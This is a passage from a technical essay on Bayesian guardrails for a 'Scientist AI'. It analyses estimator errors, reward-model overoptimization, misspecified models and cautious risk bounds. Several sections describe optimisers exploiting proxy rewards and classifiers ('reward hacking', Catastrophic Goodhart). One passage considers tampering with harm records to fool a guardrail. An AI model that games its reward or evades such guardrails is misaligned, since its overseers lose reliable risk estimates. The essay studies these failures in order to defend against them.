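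The trained language model therefore corresponds to the hypothesis sampler, and the reward model to the likelihood estimator. If the reward errors have standard deviation σ, then s = σ/β, so halving the penalty β doubles s and quadruples the average overstatement in nats. A Scientist AI has no adjustable β, but its log-likelihoods and their errors grow in magnitude with more data.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution, which corresponds to the estimator gap, from approximating the right one badly, which corresponds to the sampler gap. The analogy is limited because a reward measures preference rather than the probability of data, and because practical training only approximates the optimum.

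### Optimising against a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. The ground-truth score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept improving. More training data and larger proxies gave better results.

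If a proxy's errors are normal and independent of true quality, a fixed share of any gain in its score reflects a gain in true quality. According to Gao and colleagues, that share is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the variances of true quality and error. The selection effect implies the same split. If the correct log-likelihoods have standard deviation t and the estimator's errors have standard deviation s, the sampler's proposals are on average t² nats better than typical hypotheses, and the estimator overstates them by a further s² nats. Under these assumptions, true quality never falls as the proxy's score rises. It did fall in the experiment, so Gao and colleagues infer that the errors did not meet the assumptions or that some other process was at work.

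A newer experiment avoids training a sampler. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they collected 8,192 responses and scored them all with both models, so they could compute the posterior-shaped weights exactly within each set. The sampler gap within each set was therefore zero, and errors in the proxy explain why its choices fell short of the best in the set.

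The highest ground-truth gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. Choosing the single best-scoring response gave a similar pattern. According to the paper's theory, the KL divergence should grow only as fast as log M, because optimising harder than the data support risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

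The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, and correcting for response length did not prevent quality from declining.

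### Heavy-tailed errors

The selection effect is finite only if exp(ε) has a finite average. Normal errors meet this condition because large errors become rare faster than their weights grow. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, the average is infinite. As the number of hypotheses grows, the one with the largest error can then receive almost all the probability.

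For example, among a million otherwise equal hypotheses whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the largest error is about 10 nats if the errors are normal. If they follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the largest is roughly 120 nats, which multiplies the estimated likelihood by about 10⁵². No plausible advantage in the evidence would offset that. Exponential tails, which do not count as heavy, can cause the same breakdown. With Laplace errors, it occurs once the standard deviation reaches about 1.4 nats.

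Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the rewards of the original model's responses are heavy-tailed, some trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. To add about c to the average reward, they raise the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t. The KL divergence this requires shrinks to zero as t grows. When the heavy tail comes from error, average reward can rise without any improvement in true quality. They also prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit.

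To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

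This is reassuring for those reward models, but the tests measured the tails of the rewards, and the errors could have different tails. Kwa and colleagues also say that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice.

An estimated probability cannot exceed one, whereas a reward may have no upper bound. This limits how far the estimator can overstate a likelihood, but it still allows large errors on a large dataset. If the correct likelihood is exp(−1,000), the estimator could overstate it by up to 1,000 nats.

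### Molecules and a second classifier

Drug researchers have compared the score that guides a generator with scores from separately trained models. Renz and colleagues reported such an experiment in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated and reinterpreted it in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022).

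Renz and colleagues used three datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, each recording which molecules were active against a particular protein. Only 40 to 140 molecules in each dataset were active. The researchers split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers. The first was trained on one half, and three different molecule generators tried to maximise its score. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. As the generators raised the first classifier's score, the other two scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the first classifier.

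Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset and found that the classifiers already disagreed about ordinary molecules. For the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, its scores and those of the classifier trained on the other half differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used these differences to predict how the other classifiers would score the generated molecules. The actual scores did not fall below the predicted range, so the initial disagreement was enough to explain the results.

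They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they matched similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. In the other, they made the classifiers less sensitive to individual training examples. All the scores now rose together. But the researchers had also started the generators from molecules in the held-out set, which kept the search closer to the training data, so the better classifiers may not be the only reason.

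According to this reply, the classifiers are at fault rather than the generators, but even a faithful sampler would produce a disproportionate number of molecules that the classifiers overrate. Picking the highest-scoring molecules from an ordinary dataset also favours those with inflated scores, which would explain why the disagreement was greatest at the highest scores.

Agreement between the classifiers did not make the molecules useful either. On the repaired tasks, one generator still produced chemically implausible structures, including long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues treat this poor chemistry as a largely separate problem. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), researchers optimised only a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, and got heavy, greasy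 molecules with excellent scores. Such molecules tend to dissolve poorly and bind to many different proteins.

### Language models as likelihoods

A language model can supply likelihoods for explanations written in words. Given a question x and a known answer y, the posterior probability of an explanation z is proportional to p(z | x) × p(y | x, z). One language model can estimate both the probability of the explanation given the question and the probability of the answer given the question and the explanation. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2024, Hu, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of reasoning approximately from such a posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar for a Scientist AI, which would generate short explanations while answering a question.

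The likelihood in this method measures how strongly a passage leads the language model to expect the answer. Sound reasoning can raise that expectation, but so can stating the answer or repeating phrases that often come before it. The prior p(z | x) penalises such passages only if they are improbable as text. A sampler that matched the posterior perfectly could therefore produce many passages that predict the answer without explaining it.

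Small errors in each word's estimate also add up over a long text. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a 400-word text has s = 2, which again gives a factor of 55.

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, developers do not need to estimate its likelihood. The reward then depends only on the final answer, so a chain of reasoning in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a valid one.

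### Theories that are costly to compute with

Bengio and colleagues expect a bias against theories that need a lot of computation, whereas the errors described so far had no preferred direction. A detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few outcomes. A network that cannot compute which outcomes those are will spread the probability over too many.

Suppose a theory implies that one particular result out of 1,024 possible results will occur, and it does. The correct likelihood is 1. An estimator that cannot do the calculation might give every result the same probability, 1/1,024. This penalizes the theory as much as ten extra bits of description would in the prior. A second independent experiment of the same kind would add the same penalty again.

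Unlike independent errors, this error does not average out when the system combines many hypotheses. If a drug does harm only through a complicated chain of reactions, the estimator may understate the likelihood of the theories that predict the harm. The system would then underestimate the risk, even though nothing in the estimator's training favoured a low estimate.

Limited computation can also make an estimator overstate likelihoods. Suppose each theory leaves many facts unstated, and one in 1,000 combinations of those facts fits the data. An estimator that tries 100 random combinations will miss the fitting ones about 90% of the time and return a likelihood of zero. When it does find one, its estimate is at least ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a faithful sampler proposes only the theories whose likelihoods the estimator has overstated.

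### Exact answers on small problems

Researchers could measure these errors most directly on problems small enough to solve exactly. There are only 543 causal graphs with four variables and 29,281 with five, so researchers could check the estimator's output for every graph, using statistical models with exact likelihood formulas. This would show the size of s, whether the errors have heavy tails, and whether they differ between kinds of hypothesis.

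The researchers would need to compare the average error among the sampler's proposals with the average error among hypotheses drawn from the prior. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the average is higher by s² among the proposals. If they tested only hypotheses from the prior, they could find an average error near zero and miss the overstatement.

If the errors were normal, engineers could use the measurements to correct the estimates. They would subtract s²/2 from each estimated log-likelihood, using the value of s for that kind of hypothesis, so that exp(ε) averages one in every group. In the earlier example, this would bring the probability of harm from 47% back to about 80%.

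Small problems, however, are a poor test of the error that Bengio and colleagues expect, because exact calculation is easy on them. Researchers could make the test harder by limiting the estimator's size or computing time until it could not handle the hardest graphs. They would still have to assume that the pattern of errors carried over to theories of the world.

### Safety margins

Bengio and colleagues suggest putting confidence intervals around the system's probabilities and using a stricter threshold when the intervals are wide. These intervals have to account for how the sampler selects hypotheses. With s = 2, an interval of 3.9 nats on either side of the estimate contains the correct log-likelihood for 95% of all hypotheses, but for only 48% of the sampler's proposals.

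The direction of the margin also matters. Engineers who train language models sometimes subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards, so that the model avoids responses the reward model may have misjudged. The same rule in a guardrail would lower the probability of uncertain hypotheses that predict harm, making an action look safer. A cautious guardrail would instead raise the likelihoods of hypotheses that predict harm and lower those of hypotheses that don't. A margin of one nat each way multiplies the odds of harm by 7.4, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would accept only actions whose original estimated risk was below about 0.14%.

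### A second estimator

On problems too large to solve exactly, developers can train a second estimator on separate data and use it to score the sampler's proposals. If the two estimators' errors are independent, the second has an average error of zero on these proposals, so the average gap between the two estimates equals the first estimator's average overstatement. If an estimator is also too high or too low by the same amount for every hypothesis, developers can remove that constant by subtracting the average gap for hypotheses drawn from the prior.

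If the errors have correlation ρ, selecting hypotheses that the first estimator overstates also selects some that the second overstates. With the same s for both, the second estimator's average error is ρs², and the gap shrinks to (1 − ρ)s². These are the averages in nats for s = 2:

| Correlation of errors | First estimator's overstatement | Second estimator's overstatement | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
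| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.75, developers would see a gap of 1 nat and might conclude that the first estimator was too high by a factor of 2.7, when the real factor was 55.

Reward models are more likely to share errors when they come from the same pretraining run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and scored its choice with the others. Models from the same pretraining run overrated the choice, while models from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. The difference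 persisted in larger models.

A second estimator fine-tuned from the same base model would therefore hide part of the overstatement. A separate training run is better, but it does not remove every shared error. All the models in the experiment were trained on the same text, and Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that none of them penalised. For instance, optimising for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and optimising for helpfulness made answers formulaic.

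### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers could also average the log-likelihoods of several estimators. For J estimators with equal error variance and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

s² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The average overstatement among the proposals equals this variance. With s = 2 and four independent estimators, it falls from 4 nats to 1. But as J grows, it approaches ρs², so adding estimators cannot remove the overstatement that comes from their shared errors.

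*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that a panel of four AI judges reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. Four likelihood estimators whose errors overlapped that much would leave an overstatement of 2.7 nats, a factor of about 14. The measurement may exaggerate the overlap because its reference was another learned judge, and any random error in the reference looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

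Ensembles bring some benefit. In a test on 120 school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model. A panel of five judges chose correct answers an average of 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overstated the quality of its choices less. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did not clearly improve on a plain average.

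The judges' scores alone are not enough to determine how much error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Suppose every judge's score is the true quality plus an error. Adding any amount h to the quality of a response and subtracting h from each judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so unanimity may reflect either a good response or a shared mistake. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of checked responses, and they estimate that their method would need around 100,000 to give a useful guarantee.

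A Scientist AI's developers would find it hard to build estimators with independent errors. Two estimators trained on synthetic examples from the same world model can both inherit its mistakes. Even with entirely separate data, two networks of similar size may underestimate the likelihoods of the same computationally demanding theories. To expose that error, the second estimator would need much more computation than the first, perhaps to run a slow simulation for a small set of theories. The set would have to include theories the sampler had not proposed, since a faithful sampler would seldom propose the ones whose likelihoods the first estimator had underestimated.

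## When no available hypothesis is true, or the data cannot decide

Even if the estimator computes every likelihood correctly and the sampler matches it, so that the system reports the exact posterior P_n, its answers can be wrong because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses under consideration. If all of them are false, the posterior favours the one that fits the data best. The prior alone determines the relative probability of two hypotheses that fit equally well.

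### Settling on the least wrong hypothesis

Suppose a drug harms 10% of patients, but the system considers only two hypotheses: that it harms 5% and that it harms 20%. In a trial, the drug harms 100 of 1,000 patients. The likelihood of the 5% hypothesis divided by that of the 20% hypothesis is

(0.05/0.20)¹⁰⁰ × (0.95/0.80)⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 9 million

With equal priors, the system ends up assigning almost all its probability to the hypothesis that the risk is half its true value, and a larger trial would push that probability even higher.

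The general result uses the KL divergence, which here measures how badly a hypothesis h predicts data that come from P*:

KL(P*‖h) = Σ P*(x) log[P*(x)/h(x)]

The divergence is 0.021 nats for the 5% hypothesis and 0.037 for the 20% hypothesis, so each patient adds 0.016 nats on average to the log odds in favour of 5%. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even when the truth is not among them. A true hypothesis has a divergence of zero, so the posterior concentrates near it if it is available. The system grows confident whether or not a true hypothesis is available, so its confidence does not show which is the case.

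Sometimes the posterior never settles. If the drug harmed about 11% of patients, the two hypotheses would be almost equally far from the truth, and the log odds would drift randomly. After 1,000 patients, the system would, by chance alone, assign more than 99% probability to one hypothesis or the other in about three trials out of four. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example in which the posterior never converges.

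Misspecification can also make the posterior too narrow. Suppose a clerk enters each patient's record ten times, and the model treats the copies as separate patients. The estimated risk stays the same on average, but the interval around it is too narrow by a factor of √10, so a 95% interval will contain the true risk only about 46% of the time. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data usually reduces the influence of a bad prior but does not cure a misspecified model.

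### An alternating coin

Suppose a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails for 10,000 flips, starting with heads. A system considers only hypotheses in which the flips are independent and have the same unknown probability p of heads, with a prior spread evenly over all values of p. The 5,000 heads give a posterior with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the system is almost sure that p lies between 0.49 and 0.51. It gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, although anyone who looks at the sequence can see that it will be heads.

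Every likelihood in this example is correct. A fair coin with independent flips would produce this exact sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as any other sequence of that length. A faithful sampler would pass the agreement check.

A posterior predictive check can reveal the problem. The tester draws a value of p from the posterior, simulates 10,000 flips with it, calculates a summary of those flips, and repeats this many times. If the same summary of the real data falls far outside the simulated range, the model fails to capture some feature of the data.

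The result depends on the summary. The share of heads matches the model because the system fitted p to that share. But independent fair flips would switch between heads and tails about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50, and the real sequence switches 9,999 times, which is 100 standard deviations above the model's average.

A good test statistic measures something the model could not adjust to fit, such as the order of events or the differences between hospitals, but the tester has to think of what to measure.

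A wider class of hypotheses fixes the coin example. Suppose the system also considers hypotheses in which each flip differs from the one before with an unknown probability, again with a uniform prior. The marginal likelihood of this new family is about 10³⁰⁰⁸ times that of the old one. Even if describing the new family took 9,900 extra bits, each halving its prior, it would still have the higher posterior probability. The system would then assign heads a probability of 0.9999 on the next flip.

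### Misspecified simulators

Researchers can measure the effects of misspecification by training networks on a simulator and testing them on data from a slightly different process. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) reports such tests for four tasks, using 100,000 simulations for each. The researchers knew the true parameter values behind 1,000 test observations, so they could count how often each network's intervals contained the true values.

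The calibration score is how often the intervals contain the truth minus their stated confidence level, averaged over all confidence levels. Zero is ideal, and negative scores mean overconfidence. A score of −0.5 would mean that the intervals never contained the truth.

| Task | What the training simulations got wrong | Standard network | With consistency penalty | With learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
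| Tumour cells | Real tumours had lost cells from their cores | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections were reported on Mondays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Measurement noise was 20%, not 5% | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | The stars came from an unusually metal-poor group | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

A small reporting delay made the epidemic network badly overconfident. On the pendulum task, a common predictive check would not have exposed the overconfidence. This check simulates new data from the inferred parameters and measures their distance from the real observation. The overconfident standard network had an average distance of 0.13, which looks better than the 0.17 of the much better calibrated network with an error model.

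Mishra and colleagues used a consistency penalty to make a sampler agree with the prior and the likelihood. On the epidemic task, the penalty gave the smallest predictive distance of all the methods but the largest average error in the parameters. A likely reason is that the likelihood belonged to the wrong simulator, so the penalty pulled the sampler towards the wrong posterior.

### Networks that drift from their own model

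An exact calculation would also be misleading if the simulator were wrong, but an amortized network can add its own error. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that when real data look unlike the simulations, the network's output can deviate from the posterior of the model it was trained on. The output may then not correspond to any Bayesian update of that model. A converged Markov chain Monte Carlo run does not have this deviation.

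This drift is part of the sampler gap, so the agreement check can detect it if engineers run the check on the real data with a correct likelihood. A learned likelihood may also drift, since it comes from the same simulations.

The BayesFlow software that Kühmichel and colleagues describe checks for misspecification by compressing each dataset into a short summary and testing whether the real data's summary is unusual among the simulated ones. But O'Callaghan and colleagues note that a misspecified model can still produce summaries that look ordinary. In the coin example, a network that learns to infer p from independent flips needs only the share of heads, so its summary may discard the order of the flips, and the alternating sequence would then look typical.

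### Repairs and what they assume

One repair, called tempering, is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. In the example of the duplicated records, w = 0.1 corrects the overconfidence by restoring the posterior to its correct width. For the alternating coin, the same value widens the posterior standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.016 but leaves the prediction for the next flip at 50%, because tempering cannot add a missing hypothesis.

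The right value of the power w depends on how the model is wrong, which the user may not know. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) trains a single network that takes w as an input, so users can vary w without retraining and see which conclusions are stable.

Another approach gives less weight to unusual observations. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which outliers made up 10% of the data and severely biased a posterior that used a learned likelihood. The paper's own method stayed close to the correct parameters, and the paper proves that it is robust to outliers. The proof does not cover other kinds of misspecification, such as the alternating coin, which has no outliers. The method could also be dangerous in a guardrail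 because it might discount the most important evidence, such as three cases of liver failure among thousands of patients.

The learned error model in the table adds a layer of random noise between the simulator and the observations. O'Callaghan and colleagues fit this layer and the sampler together, using observations whose true parameters are unknown (10,000 in the main experiments). The method gave poor coverage when it had very few observations, and it was slightly underconfident when the simulator was right. Users must also choose what form the error can take. O'Callaghan and colleagues consider this unavoidable because, without some information about the true parameters, every method depends on its assumptions about how the simulator differs from reality.

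### When averaging hides the misfit

The conditions of the theorem about the closest hypothesis can fail in simple problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated points. Half the points had random horizontal positions between −1 and 1 and heights that varied randomly around zero. The other half lay exactly at the origin. The system considered polynomials of increasing degree, each with the same amount of noise at every horizontal position.

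The best available hypothesis, a flat line at zero, was the correct curve, had the smallest KL divergence and received a substantial prior. But as the data grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly. Removing the points at the origin, which lay exactly on the correct curve, made the predictions good again.

The real noise vanished at the origin, and no single polynomial in the class could represent that. An average over many curves can partly imitate this change in noise. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the average assigned higher probability to new data than the best single hypothesis did, even though it predicted the heights less accurately. Developers who judged such a system only by the probability it gave to new data would therefore consider it a success.

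The researchers repaired the problem by tempering, using a method that learns the power from the data. In one example, the learned power was about 0.4. They say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data. The experiment is a reason to test a Scientist AI, which answers questions by averaging over theories, on the answers people will use as well as on overall fit.

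### When hypotheses fit equally well

Even if one of the hypotheses is true, the data may not distinguish it from the others. Suppose a trial tests a drug at doses up to 50 mg and finds no harm. One hypothesis is that the drug is safe at any dose, and another is that it is safe up to 50 mg but harms every patient at 100 mg. The trial's result is equally likely under both, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds, no matter how many patients took part.

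Under the Scientist AI's prior, the odds depend on how many more bits it takes to describe the second hypothesis than the first. If these are the only two hypotheses and the second takes six extra bits, the estimated risk at 100 mg is 1/65, or 1.5%. If it takes seven, the risk is 1/129, or 0.8%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the dose in the first case and allow it in the second. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so changing the language could reverse the decision.

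Developers can look for such cases by varying the prior. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the data have not settled the question. Jewson notes that formal analyses of sensitivity to the model are rare, and that different models often have no parameters in common. Analysts can still compare such models by their predictions.

Amortized networks reduce the computation needed for the comparison because they can take the prior as an input. Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, trained a network to find formulas for a curve, with a setting that controls how strongly the prior favours simple ones. In one example, the network was given the curve only for x below 10. It produced a formula with two terms under a prior favouring simple formulas and one with nine terms under a prior favouring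 complex formulas. Both fitted the observed part of the curve, but beyond 10 the predictions of the complex formulas strayed and became more uncertain. A new observation in that range would help to choose between the formulas.

With 24 hours of training, the network stayed accurate for families of up to about a billion models, but its performance fell for larger ones. A Scientist AI would have far more theories to consider.

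### Priors that come from training data

A network can also learn a prior from its training examples. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated gamma rays like those from the Crab Nebula, to infer each ray's energy and direction from the shower of particles it produces in the atmosphere. The network's 90% regions contained the true values 86% of the time for the Crab Nebula, 81% for a bright distant galaxy and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal. The simulated physics of the showers was the same in all three cases, but the dark matter signal included more high-energy rays, which were rare in the training data.

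In a second case, Carzon and colleagues inferred five properties of a star from its brightness at several wavelengths, once with each of two Milky Way models as the prior. The two posteriors conflicted, and for a star like this one, neither model's 90% region had a realistic chance of containing all five true values.

Their correction, Frequentist-Bayes, uses labelled examples, which are observations whose true parameters are known. For each possible parameter value, it estimates the distribution of posterior densities the network gives that value when it is the true one. For a new observation, it keeps every value whose density is above the lowest 10% of that value's distribution. With enough examples, the resulting sets contain the true value 90% of the time, whatever that value is and whichever prior the network used, though a bad prior makes the sets larger. In the Milky Way example,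 this correction resolved the conflict between the two models.

The labelled examples must come from the same physical process as the new cases. Developers of a Scientist AI could collect them for quantities that people can later measure, but not for theories whose truth nobody knows. The method also returns a set of possible values, whereas a guardrail needs a single risk estimate. The guardrail could use the highest risk in the set.

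### What the 2026 Scientist AI paper assumes

In their 2026 technical paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out misspecification by assuming that the hypotheses include at least one correct causal model, a condition called realizability. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it yields exactly P*. They support the assumption by noting that hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

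Such a broad class would include the alternating coin. But a theory in the class can still have a tiny prior, so realizability alone doesn't limit how many observations it takes for the correct theory to become the most probable. Suppose the correct theory takes a million more bits to describe than a simple wrong one, and each observation favours it by 0.01 bits on average. It would need about 100 million observations to become as probable as the wrong theory. Until then, P_n would favour the wrong theory, much as if the correct one were missing.

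Their second assumption is that the data are informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it comes to reveal as much about the correct causal model as all the observable variables together could. This excludes a dataset that never samples some important part of the observable world, but it does not guarantee that observation can distinguish every pair of models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two models that no data could tell apart, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and another in which the mass in pounds determines the mass in kilograms. This case is harmless, but indistinguishable hypotheses about unobservable matters, such as people's intentions, may differ in important ways.

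The assumption also concerns an unlimited stream of data, while the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues say that whether this dataset contains enough information for P_n to identify the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". Their safety result measures danger relative to P_n, so it leaves out any hazard that P_n does not identify. In the example of the untested dose, a system that reproduced P_n perfectly could count as safe and still approve 100 mg.

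### A bound from cautious theories

An earlier proposal aims to bound the real risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the average over theories with the prediction of a plausible but pessimistic one. Suppose three theories disagree about the risk of an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
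| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 30% | 0.027 |
| C | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

The average risk is 4.5%. The cautious guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its risk of 30%.

If the observations are independent and the true theory has a positive prior, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and risk is at least as large, so its predicted risk can't be lower. From then on, the guardrail never underestimates the real risk, although the theorem doesn't show when that point has arrived.

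Data from an acting system are not independent, because each action affects what the system observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. They then use the highest risk under any remaining theory. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps theories A and B and gives a risk of 30%, while α = 0.005 also keeps C and gives 90%.

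The guarantee holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true theory stays in the set, so the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts is at least the real risk. But if the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻³². The guardrail's set would then include almost any theory the data had not ruled out, and some of those would predict disaster from nearly every action.

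The paper's experiment shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards, one of them true. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The formal guarantee at 90% confidence would require α below about 0.0001.

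The true theory was always among the hypotheses in this experiment, and the bound can fail without it. In the trial where the drug harmed 10% of patients, the 20% hypothesis ended with a posterior of about one in nine million. Unless α were smaller than that, the cautious guardrail would report a risk of 5%. Bengio and colleagues say that their convergence result can be adapted to the theories closest to the truth, but those theories may all underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that bounds for partial explanations might one day remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

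Bengio and colleagues also describe a pair of hypotheses that ordinary data cannot separate. In the first, the variable "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the second it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two fit equally well and keep their prior odds. If the records fail, the second will fit better, because the data are the records. A small enough α keeps both in the cautious set until then, so the guardrail could still block a first attempt to tamper with the records if the first hypothesis counts tampering as harmful.

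### Experiments that separate rival hypotheses

When the existing data cannot decide between hypotheses, developers need an observation that the hypotheses predict differently. Data from a million more patients at 50 mg would not change the odds between the two hypotheses about dose. A single test at 100 mg, perhaps on human liver cells, could distinguish them if both made clear predictions about the result.

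Statisticians often choose experiments by their expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This gain is calculated from the posterior, so it can undervalue a test when the posterior gives a true hypothesis too little probability. If the system gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 1/129, the test at 100 mg has an expected gain of only 0.07 bits, because the system already assigns a high probability to finding no harm. With equal probabilities, the gain would be 1 bit. Developers of a guardrail should therefore also consider how harmful a mistake would be, or give the rival hypotheses equal weight when they choose the test.

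The result can also show that both hypotheses are wrong. For example, one hypothesis might predict that the drug will damage none of the cell samples at 100 mg, and the other that it will damage all of them. If the drug damaged half, the right response would be to look for a third hypothesis.

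## Estimating what people say instead of what is true

An estimator can predict its training data well without estimating what its users want to know. Most text records what somebody claimed, so a network trained on text learns mainly what people write, whereas a doctor who consults a Scientist AI wants to know whether the claims are true.

### Ten sources or one

Suppose ten news sites report that a drug causes hearing loss. The system gives the claim a prior probability of 1%. Each site has a 0.8 probability of publishing such a report if the claim is true and a 0.2 probability if it is false, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 4.

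If the ten sites investigated independently, their ratios multiply. The odds rise from 1/99 to 4¹⁰/99, or about 10,600 to 1, and the claim's probability exceeds 99.9%. If nine of the sites copied the tenth without checking, there is only one piece of evidence, so the odds rise only to 4/99 and the probability is about 4%.

The agreement check passes whether the estimator assumes independence or copying. If it assumes independence and the sampler matches it, the log ratio is 6.84 for both "the claim is true" and "the claim is false". If it assumes copying, the log ratio is 1.58 for both.

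A better estimator would assign a probability to copying and average over both possibilities. If it gives only a 1% probability that nine sites copied the tenth, the probability of hearing loss is 37%, compared with 99.99% if the sites are certain to be independent. The drop is this large because ten independent sites would all make the same mistake about once in ten million cases, while a copied mistake requires only one site to be wrong, which happens one time in five. If copying and independence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of hearing loss falls to 4.4%.

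Now suppose the estimator has to predict what an eleventh site will publish. If the sites copy one another, the eleventh will almost certainly repeat the report, so an estimate near 100% is correct. The probability that the drug causes hearing loss is still about 4%. Training on more news reports would improve these predictions but would not necessarily make the estimator's answer about the drug more accurate.

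### Recording claims as claims

LawZero's remedy is to change the form of the training data, a process it calls contextualization. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the observation that even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

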